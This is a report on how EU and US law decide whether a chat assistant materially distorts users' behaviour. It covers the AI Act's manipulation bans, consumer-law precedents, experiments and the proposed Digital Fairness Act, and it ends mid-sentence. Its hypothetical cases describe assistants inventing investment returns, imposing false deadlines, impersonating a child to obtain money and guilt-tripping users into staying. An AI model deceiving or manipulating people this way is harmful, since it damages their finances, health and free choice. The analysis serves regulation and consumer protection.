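# Measuring when a chat assistant materially distorts behaviour

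## What the EU prohibition says and what has to be proved

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, lists the practices the Act bans. Two of the bans concern influence over people. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both bans can apply to chat assistants such as ChatGPT, but only where the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to follow. The Act gives no number, test or study design for deciding when a distortion is material.

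Suppose a man with €20,000 in savings asks an assistant where to put the money. Over one evening, the assistant recommends a speculative crypto token, cites past returns that never happened, warns that the offer closes at midnight and reassures him whenever he raises a doubt. He buys €18,000 worth and loses most of it within a month. He complains to the national regulator, which must decide whether the company behind the assistant broke Article 5 or he merely took bad advice.

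### The conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

The fullest official interpretation of the article is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published an approved draft in February 2025 and formally adopted the Guidelines in July. A University of Trento summary of the July version, BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), lists the same conditions, enforcers and fines as the February draft, which suggests that the substance carried over, though the wording may have changed.

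The Commission divides the prohibition into four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have either the aim or the result of materially distorting how a person or group behaves. That means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
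4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to do so.

All four conditions must hold at once, and there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distortion and from the distortion to the harm.

Market placement is easy to prove. The ban applies to providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and to deployers, who use it professionally, such as a broker that builds an assistant into its trading app. The Commission uses a general-purpose chatbot as an example, and expects the provider to take proportionate precautions before release: safe design, technical safeguards, limits on use, and clear information for users.

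The technique is harder to prove. Subliminal techniques use stimuli that people cannot consciously perceive, such as images flashed too briefly to register, and they matter little in a typed conversation. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to steer people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. The midnight deadline may be one. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving. Despite the word "purposefully", the European Commission does not require that a person planned the manipulation. A system may learn it from examples in its training data, or because training on human ratings happened to reward it. *Recital 29*, the passage of the Act's preamble that explains these bans, extends them to techniques that people notice but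 cannot control or resist, so the man's sense that he was under pressure would not take his case outside the ban.

Language models sometimes produce falsehoods that nobody designed, known as hallucinations, and the invented record of returns may be one. The European Commission would not necessarily treat incidental hallucination as a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has told users about the problem, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive contexts. Its examples of such contexts are health, education and elections. Finance is not listed, but the list is only illustrative. The Commission makes a similar allowance for "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A regulator would therefore want to know not only what the assistant wrote that evening, but also how often it invents returns, whether the errors favour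 buying and whether they become more frequent when a user hesitates.

### When influence becomes material distortion

The words "materially distort" and the benchmark of the average person in the group concerned both come from EU consumer law. When manipulation is personalised and an average would be misleading, the European Commission allows authorities to look at specific individuals instead. This matters for chat assistants because each user has a different conversation.

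The Commission takes material distortion to mean a substantial impact on behaviour, as opposed to a minor influence. It likewise takes appreciable impairment to mean a substantial reduction in a person's ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. To make an informed decision, in its view, people must understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Few investors would ordinarily meet that standard in full, so it is more useful to compare how well the man understood his choice after the conversation with how well he would have understood it without the false record and the deadline.

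Persuasion itself remains lawful. An assistant may argue for a product and appeal to emotion as well as reason, provided that it gives relevant and accurate information, is open about its objectives and leaves users able to weigh what they read. The Commission also treats compliance with other laws, such as those on data protection, as a sign that a practice is lawful, and under Recital 29 ordinary advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. If the assistant had explained the token's risks and still recommended it, the man might have lost just as much money without any breach of Article 5.

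The article covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so the company need not have intended the distortion. Recital 29 adds that an intention to cause significant harm is also unnecessary. It is less settled how much proof of an actual effect the article requires. Its wording refers to causing people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, which seems to require an effect that has already happened. The European Commission reads it more loosely. By analogy with consumer law, it holds that the effects need not have fully materialised if there is sufficient indication that they are likely. It says the assessment should consider all the circumstances, existing scientific knowledge and methods, and what is known about the system's impact in real life. In one of its examples, a wellbeing chatbot pushes users to exercise excessively without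 rest or water. The Commission considers it enough that the chatbot can distort some users' behaviour in a seriously harmful way and that the provider has not taken appropriate precautions.

Denmark's regulator seems to ask for more. *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2025), the Danish Agency for Digital Government's guide to Article 5(1)(a), requires an authority to be able to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the person would not have taken the decision without the system's influence. The agency compares the decision with the person's usual choices, preferences and attitudes, and considers how intensively the system interacted with the person and what else influenced them. If people would most probably have acted the same way regardless, that counts against a material distortion. So it would matter a good deal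 whether the man had bought tokens before or had kept his money in a savings account for twenty years.

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen works through an invented case in three steps. First, a chatbot texts parents, posing as their teenage child, and asks for a small sum. Parents often send their children money, so the request alone may not distort their behaviour. The chatbot then attaches a fake penalty fare from a train journey, payable to an unknown account. A parent is less likely to make that payment in normal circumstances, but can still look at the claim critically. Finally, the chatbot sends frequent emotional messages and demands immediate payment, and the parent pays without checking the account details. The agency sees good grounds only at this third step for concluding that the parent took a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

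The two readings require different evidence from a regulator. An experiment showing that an assistant's technique changes what some users do could support a finding that the technique is likely to distort behaviour, which is the Commission's test. The experiment alone would not prove that this man would otherwise have kept his money. Neither the Commission's guidance nor the Danish agency's binds the Court of Justice, which has the final say on which reading is right.

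### Significant harm and its cause

The Act leaves "significant harm" undefined. Recital 29 describes it as sufficiently important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, including harms that build up over time. The European Commission's factors for judging it are the harm's severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, intensity, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. Scale includes the number of people affected, although the Commission also wants the individual effects to be material in each case. Bruises and temporary discomfort fall below the threshold. Psychological harm is the hardest kind to assess, because it can build up unnoticed and is difficult to measure.

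Losing most of €18,000 out of €20,000 would probably qualify as significant harm. The examples given by Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen include a person who pays out a large share of their wealth and cannot recover it without help. An actual loss also makes the case easier to bring. The article covers harm that is only reasonably likely, but the Danish agency warns that this likelihood is hard to prove in practice, and it expects the bar to be high where nobody can point to direct, actual harm.

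The company might argue that the market caused his losses. Under Recital 29, factors outside the system that a provider could neither foresee nor control may rule out an intention to distort behaviour. The European Commission treats such factors as irrelevant when it assesses the causal link to harm. The Commission's example is a person who becomes depressed because of events in their private life unrelated to the system. The company's argument looks weak here, since heavy losses are a foreseeable result of urging someone to put nearly all his savings into a speculative token. It would be stronger if the assistant had persuaded him to buy a broad share fund the week before a crash.

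The Commission's general advice is to read the scope of the Article 5 bans narrowly, because breaches interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines. But it also advises a comprehensive approach to harm that includes indirect and systemic effects, and it recommends precaution where children or other vulnerable groups face possible significant harm and the evidence is uncertain. A regulator could therefore decide a borderline case either way, depending on which passage it starts from.

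### How Article 5(1)(b) differs

If the investor is 79 and his memory is failing, or he is deep in debt and desperate for a way out, Article 5(1)(b) may apply. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The aim or result must be a material distortion of behaviour that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The regulator would have to show that the system exploited the vulnerability, which the European Commission understands as objectively making use of it in a harmful manner. The regulator would not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.

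Point (b) also does not require that the person's ability to make an informed decision be appreciably impaired. The Commission explains that the people point (b) protects already have a reduced capacity to make such decisions and cannot defend themselves as other adults might. The clause about a decision the person would not otherwise have taken is missing too. This gives the regulator less to prove, but a comparison is still needed, because behaviour can hardly count as distorted unless it differs from what the person would have done anyway.

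The protected category of "a specific social or economic situation" means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty or ethnic and religious minorities. It can include temporary circumstances such as unemployment, over-indebtedness or migration status. Loneliness does not count, because anyone may experience it. This leaves a considerable gap for companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, although the Commission notes that exploiting loneliness may still fall under point (a).

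When both points could apply, the Commission looks at the dominant aspect of the conduct. Point (a) takes precedence if the manipulation would work on people regardless of their vulnerabilities, and point (b) takes precedence if it targets a protected group. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen gives point (b) priority whenever significant harm has occurred and people with particular vulnerabilities are involved.

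### Who enforces the rule, and where enforcement stands

National market surveillance authorities, which supervise products sold in the EU, enforce Article 5 on their own initiative or after a complaint. A company that breaches it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's AI Office also has a role in supervising many chat assistants. Article 75 of the original *EU AI Act* gave the Office power to supervise a system if its provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as is the case for most of the best-known assistants. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the article in July 2026. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*, gives the Office exclusive competence over certain systems, including any that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated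 under EU law.

The Omnibus also added to Article 5. The Slovenian regulator, AKOS, describes two new prohibitions and no change to points (a) or (b) in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new prohibitions cover AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and they took effect on 2 December 2026.

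Enforcement is very new. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), gives 2 August 2025 as the start of the penalties regime, but the rules on enforcing the prohibitions began to apply only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). When the Commission completed that report in May 2026, member states were still designating their authorities, and those it had consulted said there was a lack of practical experience and concrete cases. The Commission thought that the most harmful self-help chatbots, and companion chatbots that manipulate users or exploit their vulnerabilities, might fall under points (a) and (b), and it promised to monitor both.

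Denmark acted early on the bans. Its authority for points (a) and (b), among others, is Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, according to the agency's general guide, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. By September 2026 it had completed its first inspections of prohibited AI practices, in telemarketing among other sectors, according to the agency's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). An inspection checks compliance and does not imply that the agency found a breach. Any ruling on manipulation by a chatbot would have to date from the four months since August, and the official guidance still illustrates the bans with hypothetical cases.

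### Statistical terms used in the evidence

With so little case law, much of the evidence a regulator could use comes from experiments on groups of people. For example, researchers might randomly assign half of 2,000 savers to an assistant that uses false deadlines. The other half, the *control group*, get the same assistant without them. This random assignment, called *randomisation*, makes the two groups alike on average in wealth, appetite for risk and traits that nobody measured. If the groups then differ in what they buy by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the deadlines.

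If 120 of the 1,000 people who saw deadlines buy the token, against 80 of the 1,000 in the control group, the shares are 12% and 8%. The *percentage-point effect* is the difference between them, 4 points, which means the deadlines produced about 40 extra purchases per 1,000 people. Someone writing a press release might call the same result a 50% increase, because 12 is 50% more than 8.

Many studies report an *odds ratio* instead. The odds of buying are the number of people who buy divided by the number who do not, which is 120/880 (about 0.136) with deadlines and 80/920 (about 0.087) without. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.57, where 1 would mean no difference. It is hard to tell from an odds ratio how many people changed course without also knowing what share of the control group bought. If only 1% of the control group had bought the token, the same ratio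 would mean an effect of little more than half a percentage point.

A second experiment with 2,000 other savers would give a slightly different estimate, so researchers report a *confidence interval* with each estimate. Here the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but also with every other value in the interval, which in a small experiment can include large effects.

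## How European courts decide whether a practice changes a consumer's decision

The phrase "materially distort" comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005, which governs how businesses may treat consumers. Courts have applied the directive in cases about supermarket leaflets, cable bills and bank loans. Those judgments are the closest thing to precedent for Article 5 of the AI Act, but they are an imperfect guide because the AI Act copied only part of the directive's test.

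### The wording that the AI Act borrowed

Article 2(e) of the directive defines what it means to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. Most of the definition reappears in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act.

| Element | UCPD, Article 2(e) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the influence | A commercial practice | An AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques |
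| Behaviour protected | "the economic behaviour of consumers" | "the behaviour of a person or a group of persons" |
| Impairment | "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision" | "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" |
| Changed decision | "a transactional decision that he would not have taken otherwise" | "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" |
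| Harm | No requirement | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

The AI Act drops the words "economic" and "transactional" from the directive's test, so it also covers decisions that have nothing to do with buying. It can apply, for example, if a chatbot talks someone into giving up their medication or cutting off their family. But the Act also adds a condition of significant harm, which narrows the test. A consumer who is tricked into a €15 subscription may have a good case under the directive, but a €15 loss falls far short of significant harm.

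The directive's general prohibition, in Article 5(2), covers practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort consumers' economic behaviour, or are *likely* to. The AI Act borrows the directive's definition of distortion but refers to the "objective" or "effect" of distorting behaviour, and uses "reasonably likely" only for the harm. A company could therefore object to the European Commission's view that a likely distortion is enough, since the lawmakers knew the directive's wording and left "likely" out. A regulator could answer that when one law borrows a definition from another, the existing case law on that definition normally still applies. The company's argument seems stronger where nobody can show that distortion was the system's objective.

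### The average consumer

Annex I of the directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely stating that an offer will be available only for a very limited time. A regulator does not have to prove that these practices influence consumers. For most other practices, as Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains, the question is whether the practice changes the average consumer's transactional decision, or is likely to change it.

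A transactional decision is a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or exercise a contractual right over it. Deciding to do nothing also counts. To apply the test, a court has to imagine the same offer without the unfair element. For the man who put his savings into a crypto token, it would keep the recommendation but remove the invented returns and the midnight deadline.

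The concept of the average consumer predates the directive. Gut Springenheide, a German company, sold eggs labelled "6-Korn – 10 frische Eier" (six-grain, ten fresh eggs), with a slip in each box praising the feed's effect on their quality. The six cereals made up only 60% of the feed. German food inspectors considered the label misleading, and the case reached the Federal Administrative Court. That court asked the Court of Justice whether to judge the label by real shoppers' expectations, which a survey could measure, or by an objective standard that judges could apply themselves. It also asked about the percentage of consumers who would have to be misled.

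The Court of Justice ruled in 1998 that national courts should consider the presumed expectations of an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A judge who finds this particularly difficult may order a survey or an expert report, if national law allows it. The Court did not suggest what percentage of misled consumers in a survey would justify a ban, and left national courts to determine that under their own law.

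Under the directive, if a trader directs a practice at a particular group, courts judge it by how it would affect the average member of that group. They do the same when the trader could reasonably have foreseen that the practice would affect only people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. A court might therefore judge a companion app by its effect on a typical user of such apps, who may be more attached to the chatbot than a typical adult would be.

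### Which decisions count, and how many people must be affected

An Italian supermarket's leaflet offered a laptop at an attractive price, but a customer who went to the shop during the promotion found it unavailable. The company appealed against the resulting fine. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a transactional decision includes decisions directly related to a purchase, in particular the decision to enter the shop. By the same reasoning, the investor's decision to open a trading account on the assistant's advice could count as a transactional decision even if he never bought a token.

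In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave a subscriber the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. He timed his cancellation to that date, and the company billed him a further 5,243 forints (about €18). The company argued that a single clerical error was not a commercial practice. The Court held that false information given to one consumer can be a misleading practice, even if the trader did not mean to mislead and the consumer could have found the correct date himself. The ruling helps anyone whose complaint about a chat assistant rests on a single conversation, but it does not lower the standard for how strongly a practice must influence the consumer.

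A regulator may not need to identify anyone whose decision changed. Canal Digital Danmark advertised satellite television for 99 or 149 kroner a month. The advertisements gave much less prominence to a card fee of 389 kroner, which subscribers also had to pay every six months. In 2016, the Court of Justice held that splitting a price in this way is misleading if it is likely to give the average consumer a false impression of the total and to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The national court had to judge the likely effect of the advertisements, and prosecutors did not have to find a viewer who had subscribed by mistake.

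Courts could judge these cases fairly easily without an experiment, because anyone can read a leaflet or a price advertisement and form a view of what it suggests. This is harder with a long conversation in which an assistant flatters a user, learns what worries him and adjusts its arguments.

### Cognitive biases and the Compass Banca ruling

The Court of Justice came closer to this problem in *Compass Banca*, decided on 14 November 2024. An Italian bank offered customers personal loans and unrelated insurance at the same time. The competition authority worried that customers would think they could not have one without the other, so it asked the bank to leave seven days between the signing of the two contracts. When the bank refused, the authority found the practice aggressive. The bank said it had made clear that the insurance was optional.

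The dispute was partly about *framing*, where the way a choice is presented affects what people choose even if the options stay the same. The Italian court asked whether the average consumer should still be considered perfectly rational, given what psychologists know about such effects. According to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), the Court ruled that a bias can impair the decision of even a reasonably well-informed consumer. However, the risk of a bias does not necessarily mean that a practice materially distorts behaviour. The Court also held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not automatically aggressive or unfair. If an authority establishes that the practice is unfair in a particular case, it may require a cooling-off period, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

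A regulator therefore needs more than general psychological findings to challenge a chat assistant's practice. Even if it is well known that deadlines make people hurry, the regulator would have to show that the particular deadline, in that sort of conversation, was likely to change an average user's decision.

Legal scholars disagree about how much the ruling changed. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call it a "cautious update" of the benchmark. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, is partly critical of the ruling but thinks it allows courts to take cognitive limitations into account when defining the average consumer. Both readings are compatible with the judgment, because the Court allowed national courts to consider biases but gave them little guidance on when a bias is strong enough to matter.

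### Why the test is "not statistical", and what experiments can add

Recital 18 of the directive states that the average-consumer test "is not a statistical test", and the European Commission repeats this in its 2021 guidance on the directive. The Commission says authorities and courts should be able to use their own judgement about consumers' presumed expectations, without having to commission an expert report or a poll.

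This makes sense as a rule about what regulators must do, because a small consumer authority could hardly challenge a misleading cable bill if every case required a survey. Statistical evidence is still admissible, though. *Gut Springenheide* expressly allows surveys in difficult cases, and under the recital, judges still determine the consumer's *typical* reaction, which is at least partly a question of fact.

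European courts judge a practice by how it would affect the average consumer, a legal standard of reasonable care that real people may fall short of. If 60% of participants in an experiment believed an absurd promise, a court could still decide that a reasonably observant person would not have believed it. A court could also find a practice misleading without knowing whether it had fooled 10% of customers or 70%. American courts pay much more attention to such percentages.

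Some scholars have long wanted the legal standard to reflect how consumers actually behave. Incardona and Poncibò argued in *The average consumer, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the cognitive revolution* (2007) that the average consumer reflects an economic ideal of rationality and has little to do with how individuals behave. Sibony, in *Can EU Consumer Law Benefit from Behavioural Insights?* (2014), examined how behavioural research could inform decisions under the directive. The criticism has grown for digital markets. Hinrichs and De Hert report that scholars object to the model of a rational, informed decision-maker in these markets because it leaves out power imbalances built into the technology.

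A policy brief published by the DSA Observatory (2026) proposes changing what a regulator has to prove. Under a new duty of "digital professional diligence", a company would be in breach if it exploited its advantage over consumers online or their vulnerability to its design. The duty would focus on the company's conduct and would be easier to enforce than a test based on consumers' reactions, but proving a breach would not show whether anyone had decided differently as a result.

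The case for experiments is stronger for chat assistants than for leaflets, because a judge has no single advertisement to inspect and little basis for guessing how thousands of different conversations turned out. An experiment with and without the invented returns could show whether they tend to change decisions. Researchers could also report the result separately for participants who were reasonably attentive and well informed, which would make it more useful under the legal test.

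Suppose that 12% of savers buy the token after seeing the false returns and 8% buy it without seeing them, but that among attentive, well-informed savers the figures are 9% and 8%. The company would argue that the technique mainly works on people who are less careful than the legal standard. The regulator could reply that the smaller group gives a less precise estimate, or that ordinary savers lack the knowledge the researchers required. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to measure attention and knowledge before the conversation, because an effective manipulative technique may itself distract people, and selecting participants on a later test could hide part of the effect.

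Such a study would give a court evidence about how users are likely to react, but the court would still have to decide, as a legal matter, how careful a user of this assistant ought to be and whether a difference of one or four percentage points is enough.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The directive may soon be replaced. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would repeal the directive but carry over its general clause, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices and its existing blacklist. Because a regulation applies directly, it would replace 27 sets of national rules. References to the directive in other EU laws would become references to the regulation, and the older rulings would presumably remain relevant wherever the wording stays the same.

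Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, may still change this proposal. The draft rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) write in *Digitalregeln* that, under the timetable, the rules would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. Until then, the directive remains the law.

According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the draft's general ban on manipulative interfaces, Article 10(1), would prohibit traders from designing or operating online interfaces in a manner "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or likely to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The ban is modelled on Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design, organise or operate interfaces "in a way that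 deceives or manipulates the recipients of their service", or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs users' ability to make "free and informed decisions".

Article 25 has two large gaps. It applies only to online platforms, which broadly means services that store users' information and make it available to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. An assistant that answers each user privately does not obviously qualify. Article 25 also excludes practices that the UCPD or EU data protection law already covers. Article 10 of the proposal would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would also cover practices that are likely to have a prohibited effect, while Article 25 does not include the word "likely". However, the final part of Article 10's ban would protect only economic behaviour.

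It is unclear how much evidence of influence Article 10 would require. A court might read the word "otherwise" to mean that deception and manipulation are examples of material distortion, and so require proof that they were likely to affect decisions. Or it might treat them as unlawful in themselves and require that proof only for other kinds of design.

A blacklist in Annex I would ban some designs in all circumstances, so courts would not have to decide whether those designs changed a consumer's decision. The leaked draft lists ten, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). They include false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, adds fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing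 and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. The Commission could add to the list without a new law. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, points out that existing law often prohibits such designs already, but that requiring proof of unfairness in each case has not stopped them from spreading.

The draft would also expand the description of vulnerable consumers beyond disability, age and credulity to include any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgement. A recently bereaved user of a companion chatbot might qualify. Ordinary loneliness may not be grave enough, but a consumer could at least argue that it is, whereas the Commission rules it out as a protected vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act. Some members of the European Parliament doubt that the distinction between average and vulnerable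 consumers works online. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, quotes one of them, Christel Schaldemose, as saying that most people can be deceived online and that everyone is at risk.

### When a chatbot discourages a user from leaving

The most important change for chat assistants may be Article 3(3) of the proposal, which treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see this as confirming how people already interpret the directive. The Commission took a similar view of scrolling through a social media feed in its 2021 guidance, which is not binding.

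A woman might tell a companion chatbot that she is going to bed. Some companion apps try to prolong the conversation when users say goodbye, and this one might reply that it will be lonely without her and has a secret to share. If she stays for another 40 minutes but buys nothing, the company could argue under the current directive that she made no transactional decision. Under the proposed definition, her decision to keep chatting would count as one.

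A regulator would still have to show that the reply was likely to influence the decision. Researchers could take 2,000 users who say goodbye and randomly assign 1,000 to get the emotional reply and 1,000 to get a simple "good night". If 250 people in the first group and 50 in the second were still chatting ten minutes later, the effect would be 20 percentage points. This would be good evidence that the reply keeps people in the conversation.

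Showing that more people stay would not be enough to prove material distortion, however. People might also stay if the chatbot mentioned that their train had been cancelled, and that would help them make a better decision. The regulator would need to explain why the emotional reply impairs an informed choice. It could argue that the chatbot has no secret and does not get lonely, or that the reply makes users feel guilty about leaving. A third group could receive an interesting but honest message. If the emotional reply kept many more people chatting than the honest one did, the company would find it harder to attribute the whole effect to curiosity.

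The blacklist might make the experiment unnecessary. If the chatbot pleaded with the woman several times, the regulator could call this a repeated attempt to make her reverse her decision to leave, though a single plea may not count. Much would depend on the blacklist's final wording and on whether courts regard the chatbot's sentences as part of the design of an "online interface".

Article 17 of the proposal is a separate rule on features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and another on children's online safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 covers certain interactions with AI. The Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 described the leaked draft in *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) as extending to AI systems that simulate relationships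 to prolong conversations. For adults, the main obligation is to provide an off switch.

The company might then argue that the woman could have switched off the emotional replies. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether a feature with an off switch could still be unlawful under the bans on manipulative interfaces and unfair practices, and wants lawmakers to clarify this. It would be odd if the switch were a complete defence, since users who do not realise that a reply is manipulating them have little reason to look for the switch.

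Even if the regulator won under consumer law, it might lose under the AI Act, because 40 minutes of lost sleep is not significant harm. The regulator would need evidence of something more serious, such as months of poor sleep that damaged the woman's health, and would have to link that harm to the chatbot's replies. The new definition of a transactional decision would make little difference, because Article 5(1)(a) of the Act already covers decisions of every kind.

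## How American law counts misled consumers

The Court of Justice has declined to say what share of consumers a practice must mislead before a court can ban it, but American rulings often contain a percentage. For decades, American judges have had to decide whether an advert misled enough people and whether the misleading part mattered to buyers. Their rulings show a method for measuring influence on a group, along with most of the objections a company is likely to raise, though they do not bind anyone in Europe.

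The rulings apply two laws. The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, act against deceptive practices. The Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor for false advertising. The FTC can often rely on its own reading of an advert, while the company suing under the Lanham Act usually needs a survey.

### The FTC's deception test

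The FTC (1983) explained its test in a policy statement on deception that it sent to Congress. It considers a practice deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do with regard to a product.

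The FTC does not have to show that a claim misled anyone. If a seller targets a particular group, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. Its examples include people with a terminal illness, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about a cure.

An interpretation can be reasonable even if most people do not share it. A footnote in the FTC's Policy Statement on Deception says that a material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". European courts, by contrast, look at the average consumer's typical reaction. The FTC gives no figure for a significant minority, but it excludes eccentric misunderstandings. For example, American bakers may sell "Danish pastry" even if a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

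The FTC applied this idea to ECM BioFilms, which sold an additive for making plastic "biodegradable". In survey evidence reported by the trade publication Waste360, 13% of respondents thought that an unlabelled plastic bottle would decompose fully within five years, compared with 44% to 49% when the bottle was labelled "biodegradable". The label raised the share from 16% to 44% for a food container and from 21% to 41% for a bag. The FTC concluded that the label misled a significant minority, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected ECM's challenge in *ECM BioFilms, Inc v. FTC* (2017).

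### What makes a claim material

Article 5 of the AI Act uses "materially" to describe how strongly a technique affects behaviour, whereas American law calls a claim "material" if it concerns something important enough to be likely to affect people's choices. A claim can therefore be material in the American sense even if it changes very few decisions.

The FTC presumes that a claim is material if the seller made it expressly, if the seller meant to imply it, or if it concerns health, safety or a central feature such as cost or effectiveness. Companies may rebut this presumption with evidence. When no presumption applies, the agency may look for evidence of materiality, such as a higher price, a reliable survey or credible testimony.

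In the 1980s, Kraft advertised that it used five ounces of milk to make each slice of its processed cheese, and linked the milk to the calcium that children need. But about 30% of the calcium was lost in processing. The FTC found that the adverts falsely implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and that some also falsely implied that it had more calcium than imitation slices. Kraft argued that the agency should have surveyed consumers first. In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Seventh Circuit, 1992), the court held that the FTC may rely on its own analysis when an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advert. The court also saw a good policy case for using outside evidence more often.

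Kraft also argued that the exaggeration was immaterial because only 1.7% of respondents in one survey said they would stop buying the slices if they knew about the lost calcium. The FTC pointed to other Kraft surveys, in which 71% of respondents rated calcium as extremely or very important in their decision to buy. Kraft had also kept running the adverts after warnings from a television network, its own advertising agency and a consumer group. One executive wanted to leave the wording alone because sales were growing. The Seventh Circuit accepted the FTC's inference that Kraft believed the claim was persuading people to buy.

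Neither percentage shows how many people bought the cheese because of the exaggeration. A regulator applying Article 5 would need that number, but nobody in the Kraft case measured it. The 71% cared about calcium, but might have bought the slices anyway if the advert had given the true amount. The 1.7% were predicting their own behaviour. The *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), written for American judges, warns that such predictions can be inaccurate, especially in unfamiliar situations. It adds that people often cannot say what led them to a choice.

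The same gap appears in a case about Doan's, a brand of back pain pills. Adverts that ran from 1988 to 1996 implied, without evidence, that Doan's worked better than other painkillers. Novartis, by then the brand's owner, argued that the claim could not be material because Doan's market share had grown little or not at all. It lost in *Novartis Corporation and Novartis Consumer Health, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2000). The court said that the FTC did not have to prove actual deceit, and that a material claim remains material even if the advertising fails. Flat sales would probably help a company more under Article 5, at least if the regulator relied on a technique's effect rather than its objective. Even then, the company would have to address the possibility that sales would have fallen without the adverts.

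### How a false-advertising survey works

A competitor who sues under the Lanham Act must prove, among other things, that the advert deceives or tends to deceive a substantial portion of its audience and that the deception is likely to influence purchases. If a claim is literally false, a court can act without asking whether anyone believed it. If the false message is only implied, the competitor must show "how consumers actually do react", as the Third Circuit wrote in *Johnson & Johnson-Merck Consumer Pharmaceuticals Company v. Rhone-Poulenc Rorer Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1994).

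Novartis was the accuser in the clearest example, *Novartis Consumer Health, Inc. v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck Consumer Pharmaceuticals Co* (Third Circuit, 2002). Johnson & Johnson-Merck had launched an antacid called Mylanta Night Time Strength. Novartis, which made the rival brand Maalox, said that the name and label led people to expect relief all night, when antacids wear off within an hour. Its expert ran a survey in four steps:

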